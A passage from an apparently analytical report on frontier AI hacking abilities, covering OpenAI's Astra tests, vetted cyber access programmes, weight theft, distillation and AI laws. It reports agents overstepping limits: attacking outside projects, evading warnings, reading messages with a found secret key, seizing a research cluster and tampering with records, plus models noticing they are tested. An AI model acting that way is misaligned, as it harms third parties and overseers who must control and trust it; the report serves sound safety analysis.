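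Neither test had OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched on, so that can't explain why the two models changed places. The temptations were different, however:

| | OpenAI's test | AISI's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden target | A planted service beside the task | Outside software projects and their developers |
| How the agent reaches it | Breaks into the service | Uses internet access that seems to be open by accident |
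| What an attack involves | Exploiting a flaw | Can include fake identities and winning people's trust |
| Surroundings | Working software in a closed environment | Other language models invent every response |

OpenAI's test closely resembles a failure OpenAI had already seen. The company says it did not train Astra on such traps, but it did penalize cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks. Astra may have learned to leave neighbouring systems alone without applying the same caution to strangers on the internet. AISI's simulation also resembles a real failure, in which Mythos 5 tried to plant code in an open-source project. That failure involved another company's model in another organization's test, so OpenAI had less opportunity to learn from it when training Astra.

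Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that nobody can be hurt, the 29.2% exaggerates the danger. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI released the model. Mythos 5 had wrongly made the same judgement in Anthropic's tests, so a model that attacks only what it thinks is fake can still do real damage.

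The result also depends heavily on the instructions. In an earlier round, reported in OpenAI's system card, Astra attacked outsiders in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet. This fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%) when the instructions ruled out using the internet more explicitly. The higher figure from late September probably reflects changes to the test or to the version of Astra. Clear limits evidently help a great deal, as Anthropic had argued about its own incidents, but users will often forget to state them. Astra considered what was in scope in every run that AISI examined for this. It asked for permission in 81% of cases, but sometimes went ahead after only automated replies.

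A result of zero also doesn't rule out attacks. If OpenAI had run its test 300 times without an attack, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Astra did overstep in other OpenAI tests. In simulated office work, it tried to get round a warning in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a replay of about 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, monitors flagged 34 serious oversteps by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, Astra found another program's secret key and used it to read messages without asking.

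Together, these tests support OpenAI's claim that Astra respects limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the situations OpenAI studied, but not the broader claim that Astra is safer when it has an open internet connection and a task it can't solve.

### Daybreak and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI gives vetted defenders access to more of its models' cyber abilities through a programme called Daybreak. It grew out of Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI had expanded to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*. Like Anthropic's Project Glasswing, Daybreak restricts access, but individuals as well as organizations can apply.

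OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two Daybreak tiers. Daybreak Blue offers the general models with looser safeguards, for work such as finding flaws, reviewing code and checking patches. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for security research and requires separate approval. A small group of testers got access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities at launch, and Daybreak Blue users were to get it later.

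Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a demonstration exploit with standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Defenders use these exploits to prove that a flaw is real and urgent. For authorized practice attacks on an organization's own systems, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Astra with Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced requests that go beyond the programme's purpose.

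These figures explain why security researchers complain. In August, before Astra's release, Axios reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The limits do the most harm in an emergency, as Hugging Face found in July, because an organization under attack has little time to apply for approval.

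Vetting also shifts some of the risk to approved users. Their accounts become worth stealing, so OpenAI requires individual members to use stronger login security. An approved researcher may also use the model for work that OpenAI didn't agree to. A test of how often Astra refuses unapproved users would not detect either problem.

In November, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained further to find, exploit and fix flaws, and rated it Critical as well. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* reports that Mozilla classified all 81 as high severity. Firefox had already been searched with several generations of AI models, including Mythos Preview, which found 271 flaws. The new result suggests that a well-searched program can still contain many serious flaws that only a stronger model will find. Mythos Preview's results on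 curl had suggested the opposite, but curl is a much smaller program.

OpenAI's researchers also used the model to write working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in Linux. The model scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, the previous specialized model. In a mock power plant run by the security company Dragos, an OpenAI model from Daybreak Red identified the industrial equipment by itself and found two zero-days in engineering software.

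In the test with the planted service, GPT-6 Cyber stayed in scope 99.93% of the time without special safety instructions and always with them. That is a good result, but a 0.07% failure rate would mean about seven attacks in 10,000 runs, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the July test. OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers and plans to give it to all of them. The Critical rating has determined which customers get GPT-6 Cyber, but has not prevented its release, even though its attack skills are stronger than Astra's.

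### Thresholds at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Critical is OpenAI's own category, and Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach it. Astra was not necessarily the first model with such abilities, because Anthropic had reported similar skills in Mythos Preview five months earlier.

Anthropic had no threshold comparable to OpenAI's Critical level. In 2025, its Responsible Scaling Policy set formal thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research, but listed cyber operations only as an ability that needed further investigation. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, relies on regular risk reports and published safety plans. It also dropped a pledge to pause development when safeguards are inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Two months later, Anthropic nevertheless withheld Mythos Preview from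 the public. A company can evidently be cautious without a cyber threshold, but outsiders then can't check its decision against an earlier promise.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines its cyber threshold by uplift, or how much a model helps attackers. A model reaches the threshold if it helps them enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. The company also sets a lower alert level in its tests as an early warning.

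Google DeepMind's definition is closer to the harm people want to prevent, but OpenAI's is easier to test. OpenAI could decide about Astra within weeks by watching it attack a browser. Applying Google DeepMind's definition to the same result would also require estimating who would use such an exploit, what they could already do without it, and how much damage would follow. Those estimates leave at least as much room for judgement as the word "many" in OpenAI's definition.

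### Who decides

OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, chose the tests, ran most of them, and decided what the results meant. Its internal Safety Advisory Group then made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were good enough for release. The obvious objection is that a company shouldn't judge whether its own product is safe enough to sell.

The objection applies less to the designation than to the release. By calling Astra Critical, OpenAI accepted delays, extra costs and complaints from customers, on evidence that a less cautious company could have called inconclusive. The label may also have been good advertising, since it marks Astra as exceptionally powerful, but that benefit probably did not make up for pausing OpenAI's largest training run.

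The decision that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk allowed OpenAI to start selling the model. OpenAI has published a summary of the reasoning but keeps the full report private because some details could help attackers. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it means outsiders are least able to check the judgement that was under the strongest commercial pressure.

Outside testers reduce the problem only partly. Two of them published results that complicate OpenAI's account: Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and AISI reported attacks that OpenAI's own test had not produced. But outside testers depend on the company for access and time, and none of them could have stopped the release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra. It concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence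 either way, partly because Astra so often identified its situation as a test. AISI could not finish testing how well monitors can follow Astra as an agent.

Self-assessments would be easier to check if developers fixed exact criteria before testing. OpenAI already does something like this in biology, where it sets a provisional passing score for each test with advice from outside experts. It sets no such score for the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. A score can also mislead, as the contaminated 100% on ExploitBench would have done. It would be more useful to agree in advance on which products count as hardened, how many the model has to defeat, and what help it may receive, and then to let an outside body choose the targets.

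OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as release and to reflect what future models can do. The revision could answer some of these questions. OpenAI will decide what changes, and it could set the next model's threshold higher or lower than the one Astra crossed.

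## Theft and copying of advanced models

Restricting access to a model works only as long as nobody else has a copy. Someone who stole the model's weights could bypass Daybreak, as could a company that had trained a good imitation on the model's answers. The US government accuses six Chinese companies of making such imitations on an industrial scale. Known thefts of weights are much rarer, either because thefts seldom happen or because they go unnoticed.

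### Why stolen weights are worse than a misused account

When Anthropic discovered GTG-1002, it had records of what the attackers had asked Claude to do, and it could ban their accounts. If the group had been running stolen weights on its own machines, Anthropic would have had no such records and no accounts to ban. Classifiers and account monitoring run on the developer's systems, so a stolen copy doesn't include them. The copy keeps the model's trained refusals, but AISI notes that anyone who holds the weights can often reverse that training easily. The developer can't withdraw a stolen copy, so the thief can keep using it for years.

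The thief also avoids the cost of training. RAND (2024), a US research organization, cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. A thief would still need suitable computers and the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because an engineer can remember it and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

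### RAND's five security levels

RAND's study *Securing AI Model Weights* introduced the five security levels that specialists now use to compare developers' defences. Each level describes the strongest kind of attacker the defences can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
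| 4 | Leading state-level hackers in their ordinary operations |
| 5 | The most capable state-level hackers when the target is a top priority |

Levels 4 and 5 concern similar attackers and differ mainly in how much effort those attackers make. Even level 5 does not guarantee protection. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn that level into detailed requirements, defines it as security that "could plausibly thwart" operations by such attackers.

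RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from leading AI companies, and collected ways to obtain a model's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's study, puts the number of methods at 38. RAND included some methods without public evidence of their use because several experts vouched for them or most of those who commented thought them likely. The experts also estimated which attackers could use each method. Most commented on fewer than half of the methods, and RAND published rough averages, so its assessment depends more on informed opinion than on measurement.

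According to *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, developers don't publicly state which level they meet, so the speaker could offer only a personal estimate. OpenAI has described individual measures, such as encrypting the saved versions of Astra, but outsiders can't tell from these which attackers it could stop. The July incident gives some indication, since OpenAI's own agents took administrator control of one of its research clusters, starting from inside the company's systems as a dishonest employee would. But the agents were pursuing higher test scores rather than weights, and OpenAI may guard its most valuable files better than that cluster.

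Defences that meet a security level today may not meet it next year. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with few resources increasingly capable. If a criminal group with a strong model can do what used to require an intelligence agency, defences built for level 3 will no longer stop criminal groups. Nevo, who also co-wrote the RAND study, proposes a national effort to reach level 5.

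Developers' technical know-how is even harder to protect because a person can pass it on in a short conversation, though a rival who learns a better training method still has to pay for the training. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same approach to this know-how.

### Slowing the data on its way out

The size of the weights helps defenders. Leading models take up terabytes of storage, which RAND says makes a theft easier to notice or prevent. The time a thief needs to copy one over a network is

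time = size of the weights / transfer rate

Copying one terabyte of data over a 1 gigabit per second connection takes about 2.2 hours. If the developer limits outgoing data to 1 megabyte per second, it takes about 11.6 days.

A thief can still copy a model under the limit, but only more slowly, which gives defenders time to notice. Three days after AISI's agents began to misbehave, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. At the higher speed, a thief could take the whole terabyte in less than half that time. At the lower speed, the thief would have only 26% of it after three days, which would be of little use because a model needs all its layers to produce sensible text.

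Such a limit is practical because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. A 1,000-word answer takes up about 6 kilobytes, so 1 megabyte a second is enough for roughly 170 such answers a second. A busy service would need more capacity, but the developer has to limit the total across all connections, because ten connections at 1 megabyte a second would cut the time needed to copy the weights from 11.6 days to about 28 hours. Compressing the weights would also shorten the time.

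A network limit doesn't protect copies kept elsewhere. The FAR.AI speaker says some weights are still on researchers' own machines and laptops, though developers will probably reduce this. RAND suggests interfaces that let employees use a model but not copy it, which is feasible because most jobs don't require access to the full weights.

### What the lack of known thefts can show

In 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French developer Mistral in early 2024. Such leaks become known because copies circulate publicly. An intelligence agency that stole weights would have good reason to keep them to itself, and the victim might not notice the theft. Two of the organizations that Anthropic's models had broken into did not notice the intrusions.

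The more likely a theft is to become public, the stronger the lack of reports is as evidence that none has happened. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a particular model has been stolen. Hearing nothing should lower that estimate to about 4% if a theft would become public 90% of the time, but only to about 26% if it would become public 20% of the time. The lack of reports is therefore good evidence that nobody has publicly posted the weights of today's leading closed models, but weak evidence that no state has a secret copy.

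### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation doesn't require a break-in. The developer of a new model, the "student", sends many questions to a stronger model, the "teacher", and keeps the useful answers. It then trains the student to reproduce them. For each answer, the training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability that the student assigned to the first token of the teacher's answer, p₂ the probability of the second token given the first, and so on. The loss would be zero if the student had assigned every token a probability of 1. After enough examples, the student tends to answer new questions of the same kind much as the teacher would.

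The teacher's written reasoning is especially useful because it shows the student how to reach an answer, so developers often try to hide it, but they don't always succeed. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, October 2026) reported that researchers at Xint had found a flaw in an OpenAI process that let them move reasoning from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper.

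| | Weight theft | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| What the copier gets | The model itself | Examples of its behaviour |
| Main costs | The intrusion and computers to run the model | Queries, a model to start from and further training |
| Quality of the copy | Identical to the original | Good at the skills in the examples, less reliable elsewhere |
| What the original developer can observe | Possibly nothing after the theft | The queries, often from accounts under false names |

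The queries can be cheap. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable cost $50 per million output tokens, so a billion tokens of its answers would cost $50,000. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the approach is attractive because a team can pay for one expensive query and reuse a good answer repeatedly in training.

Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power, according to the Reuters investigation in Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Distillation works better for transferring selected skills to a smaller model. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says he expects obstacles to distillation to affect mainly post-training, which refines a model between major releases.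 Pretraining, which gives a new model its basic abilities, depends much more on computing power.

Developers can make hacking skills harder to copy directly, since a model that refuses to write exploits produces no examples of them for another model to train on. But the same model will write ordinary programs and carry out long tasks, and another model that learns those skills from it will probably also become better at hacking.

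### The accusations against six Chinese companies

Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of around 670 per account, which may not look unusual for a busy programmer. By September, Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation, mostly in campaigns it attributed to Chinese developers. The increase could reflect more copying, better detection, or both.

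On September 8, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI named six Chinese AI companies in a joint advisory. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* summarize the allegations against each.

| Company | US models it allegedly distilled | Alleged purpose |
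|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, since late 2024 | V3 and R1, including reasoning and work as an agent |
| Moonshot AI | Claude, GPT and Gemini, since mid-2025 | Kimi K2 and K3, including software engineering and mathematics |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5, in late 2025 | Customer service and agent tasks in Qwen |
| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini | Reasoning and training data for M2 |
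| StepFun | Claude and GPT-5, in late 2025 and early 2026 | Coding and agent tasks in Step 4 |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, by mid-2026 | Reasoning |

The agencies say the companies spread their requests over many accounts and used resellers that removed identifying information. MiniMax allegedly redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and believe it has happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that the agencies present no direct evidence that the state organized it.

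The advisory is specific about models and methods, but outsiders can't check the account records behind it. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, says the agencies provided no evidence. That is too strong if their detailed description counts as evidence, but readers do have to trust the agencies and the American developers, which compete with the accused companies.

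The release dates also limit what the list can prove. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later in 2025, so they could have contributed only to updated versions. The timing matters because the agencies also dispute DeepSeek's claim that V3 cost $5.6 million to train, saying the figure leaves out the true cost of distilled data. Distillation may well have helped with the original V3, but most of the listed models did not exist at the time.

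The Next Web reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* reports that Agence France-Presse contacted all of them except StepFun, which it could not immediately reach, and that Moonshot declined to comment. The Chinese government rejected the accusations the next day and threatened countermeasures if the US used them to suppress Chinese companies.

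### How much did distillation contribute?

In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had made a similar accusation, saying that Moonshot distilled Fable to develop Kimi K3. Moonshot responded that the model's performance came from original changes to its architecture. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that many people, including the researcher Braden Hancock, doubted that distillation could explain K3's abilities. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) described researchers who pointed to the lack of evidence for distillation and to the model's technical innovations.

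The timing also raised doubts. ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* dates Fable's public release to July 1 and the preview of K3 to July 16. Collecting a billion tokens in 15 days would take only about 770 tokens a second, which a few dozen simultaneous conversations could supply. But Moonshot would also have had to train K3 on the results and test it in that time. Fable's answers could have improved certain skills late in K3's development, but could hardly account for the whole model. The US case against Moonshot is broader, since the September advisory lists 18 American models and goes back to mid-2025.

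Some of the best evidence that distillation matters appeared after American developers made it harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report from late November, says that Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was behind schedule. A single anonymous source familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If the source is right, Z.AI relied on distilling American models enough that restricting it helped delay GLM-5.5.

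Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. It found that the practice had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use and that Beijing encouraged it. These findings support the agencies' general picture without relying on American companies' records, but they don't confirm each allegation, because a company can distil models with permission.

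### Is distillation theft?

Distillation is legal, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The agencies accept this but object to large-scale copying that breaks the terms of use. Anthropic called unauthorized distillation "IP theft and industrial espionage" in a July statement. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said in July that sanctions would be possible when covert distillation becomes intellectual property theft, which implies that some covert distillation is not theft.

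China's commerce ministry calls distillation a neutral technique and accuses Washington of double standards, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. The ministry says American developers have distilled Chinese models too. For example, Fortune reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate some early training data for its own model. However, Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models for others to use, whereas Anthropic bars Chinese companies from using Claude.

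American developers are also in an awkward position. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that they face lawsuits from authors, artists and media companies over their training material. A court could consistently allow training on public books and forbid the use of fake accounts, but a company would have difficulty arguing that it can fairly learn from other people's work and others cannot.

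"Theft" describes taking weights better than it describes distillation. A distiller buys answers from the developer, sometimes by lying about who is buying, and uses them in a way the contract forbids, so fraud and breach of contract seem closer descriptions. At a meeting in July, Chinese officials told their US counterparts that they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

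The agencies want developers to share information about suspicious accounts and to quietly give suspected distillers worse answers. SecureWorld and The Next Web worry about mistakes. Suppose one in 1,000 heavy users is a distiller, and a detector catches 95% of distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Only about 9% of the flagged accounts would belong to distillers, and the other flagged customers would get worse answers without knowing why. A customer doing security work might miss a flaw as a result.

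### How far open-weight models lag behind

Open release lets anyone obtain a model without stealing it. Users benefit because they can run the model privately, adapt it, and rely on it not to change. But the developer gives up the same controls it would lose in a theft, and RAND notes that there is no point in guarding copies of a model that anyone can download.

AISI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed models that performed about as well on its cyber tests and comparing release dates. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, matched the best models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind. Overall, AISI estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January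 and September 2025.

AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so its results may slightly understate their capabilities. It also warns that the results don't show whether open-weight models will soon match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the lag stayed the same, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Kimi K3 still trailed the leading closed US models when AISI and CAISI tested it in July.

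The faster models improve, the larger the difference in ability that a given lag represents. AISI estimated in February that time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of 4 to 7 months means that the closed models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. If horizons doubled every two months, as the jump to Mythos Preview might suggest, the tasks would be 4 to 11 times as long.

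Lower prices can make up for some of the difference in capability. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker could make about 45 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. On a task where V4-Pro succeeded 5% of the time, 45 independent attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁴⁵). The price difference was smaller for GLM-5.2, which cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6.

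AISI based these costs on advertised prices for hosted models. An attacker who wants to avoid outside monitoring also has to supply the hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, which would fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. Running it privately would take a cluster of expensive processors, so for now the largest open-weight models are more useful to a state or a rich criminal group than to someone with a laptop.

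### How much time does weight security buy?

If an open-weight model will match a closed one anyway, a thief gains only the time until that happens:

time gained = lag − age of the model at the time of the theft

With a lag of 4 to 7 months, someone who steals a model on its release day gains 4 to 7 months. Stealing it three months later gains 1 to 4 months, and stealing it two months before release gains 6 to 9. Developers therefore have the most to protect while a model is still in development. After release, guarding the model soon loses most of its security value, though it may still have commercial value.

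A few months is enough time for some defensive work, though at the pace Mosk measured, the 13 firms would get through at most a third of the serious flaws from Glasswing's first weeks. But developers keep releasing stronger models, and good security would delay thieves' access to each new one.

The lag also depends on how often open-weight developers release models. Suppose there is only one such developer, its new model matches closed models from five months earlier, and its next one will appear six months later with the same lag. A closed model slightly better than the current open one will go unmatched for nearly 11 months after its release. If the interval between open releases doubles to a year, this becomes nearly 17 months. Several developers with staggered releases would shorten the wait.

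Reuters' sources say that Moonshot's usual six months between major releases could become a year or more if it loses access to overseas computing power, and one of them expects Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027. A US rule that took effect on November 19 requires certain overseas data centres to obtain a licence before they provide Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing power. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that the effect will vary, because Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas centres, while Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with the Chinese chipmaker Huawei.

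The lag could also shrink. It fell between 2025 and mid-2026, and when Heldt and colleagues tested models on a few pieces of software, Z.AI's GLM-5.3 did almost as well as Claude Opus 5 at attacking them. If distillation helps open-weight developers catch up, blocking it would lengthen the lag and make weight security more valuable. Even strong weight security would achieve much less if rivals could copy most of a model's useful skills by training on its answers.

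These estimates assume that a thief keeps the stolen model private. If the thief published the weights, the lag behind that model would drop to zero, and every attacker with enough computing power could use it without safeguards.

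## Laws and agreements that rely on developers' own forecasts

If open-weight models match closed ones within months, governments have little time to respond to a new ability. By December 2026, the EU, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws covering the most capable models, and the US government had added two voluntary arrangements. Most of these laws and arrangements leave the developer to decide what level of hacking ability is dangerous and to test whether its model has reached it.

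| Rule | What triggers a duty | Who measures the ability | If the measurement is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Training with more than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the European Commission | The developer, often with outside evaluators | The Commission can test the model itself and fine the developer |
| California's SB 53 | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require over $500 million in revenue | The developer | No penalty for a reasonable statement made in good faith |
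| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same as in California | The developer | Fines for false statements or for breaking its own framework |
| US testing framework, August 2026 | The developer's choice to take part | The US government, in classified tests | No penalty |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The developer's signature | The developer and an outside auditor or evaluator | No penalty |

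### Computing power as a trigger

The EU and the two states start with computing power because a developer can calculate it before training begins, but it is only a rough guide to ability. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year. After about two years (ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1), a model trained with 10²⁵ operations could match an earlier one that took 10²⁶, yet it would fall outside the state laws. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's database entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), allows for this by requiring a state department to recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

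Under the EU AI Act, a model is presumed to carry "systemic risk" if the computing power used to train it exceeds a set threshold. Its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025, which names cyber offence as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The cyber offence category covers models that make sophisticated attacks much easier for newcomers, or that automate work such as finding vulnerabilities.

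Signatories to the code define levels of risk and estimate when a model of theirs will exceed the highest level their models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. If signatories do this carefully, regulators will have a record of expectations, which was missing or vague in most earlier cases. There is no penalty for a wrong estimate in itself, but the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking its duties.

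The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the EU market, so it may not cover a model that a developer uses only internally. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack used a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. SB 53 does cover internal use, and requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of the catastrophic risk from that use.

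### What counts as a cyber catastrophe in California and New York

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. They must also summarize their risk assessments when they release a model.

The definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks only narrowly. A single incident would have to contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. The model would also have to carry out the cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", or escape the control of its developer or user. Because GTG-1002's operators approved each major escalation, a similar campaign would arguably not count even if it caused over $1 billion in damage.

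Developers have to report even less, because a "critical safety incident" in most cases involves harm that has already happened, and a theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a thief waited months before using the stolen copy, the developer would have nothing to report under this law until someone was hurt. The EU code is stricter and requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including a theft of its weights, within five days.

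SB 53 makes an exception for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The break-in at Hugging Face caused no known injuries and no reported damage near $1 billion, so whether OpenAI had to report it probably depends on this exception. Agents tampered with some of their records, but the changes investigators found were small trials, and a lawyer could argue either that the exception applies or that it doesn't.

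A developer that misjudges its own model has probably not broken the law. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that follows its published framework complies with the law even if its tests miss an ability. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold for a large developer.

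New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk and requires the same kind of framework. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat violations can cost $3 million. The Act also creates an office that can require further reports without waiting for the legislature. According to Morrison Foerster, this power could matter more than the higher fines because the office could close some gaps in what developers report.

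Neither California nor New York requires an outside audit. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York left audits out of its final law. Illinois's SB 315 does require safety audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) adds that California created a process for validating AI auditors in October. The audits in the earlier California bill would have checked whether developers followed their own safety protocols. An auditor with only that task could not report that a developer had set its threshold too high.

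### Voluntary testing and the White House accord

The US government measures hacking ability itself, but only in models that developers voluntarily submit. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, told officials to develop classified tests and a voluntary framework for using them. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order does not authorize any compulsory licence or approval.

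Officials finished the framework in early August. The White House did not immediately explain which metrics it would use or how it would report the results, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Keeping the framework secret makes it harder for developers to train their models for the test. But if the NSA underestimates a model, outsiders can't notice the mistake, and the developer has no reason to correct it.

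CAISI runs separate tests under agreements with developers. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, often with a model's safeguards reduced or removed.

On September 29, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which sets no capability threshold. In the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies promise controls to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". They also promise an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the work.

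The promise about unintended hacking covers the summer's break-ins better than the state laws do, because it applies whether or not anyone is hurt. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The companies plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, and Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

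### Why surprise became a problem for government

The idea that unexpected abilities call for regulation predates these rules. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues observed in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that a language model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but its success at a particular task can jump. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. A version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%. Developers could therefore be confident that a larger model would be better without knowing what it would be able to do.

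*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) based its legal proposals on three problems: dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly, misuse of a released model is hard to prevent, and abilities can spread quickly through open release, theft or imitation. It proposed safety standards, reporting duties that let regulators see what developers are building, and powers to enforce the standards, possibly including licences. The laws of 2025 and 2026 adopted reporting duties but left developers to set most of the standards.

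Applied to hacking, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- Developers can't reliably predict when a model will gain a dangerous ability.
- Protections take longer to prepare than the ability takes to appear or spread.
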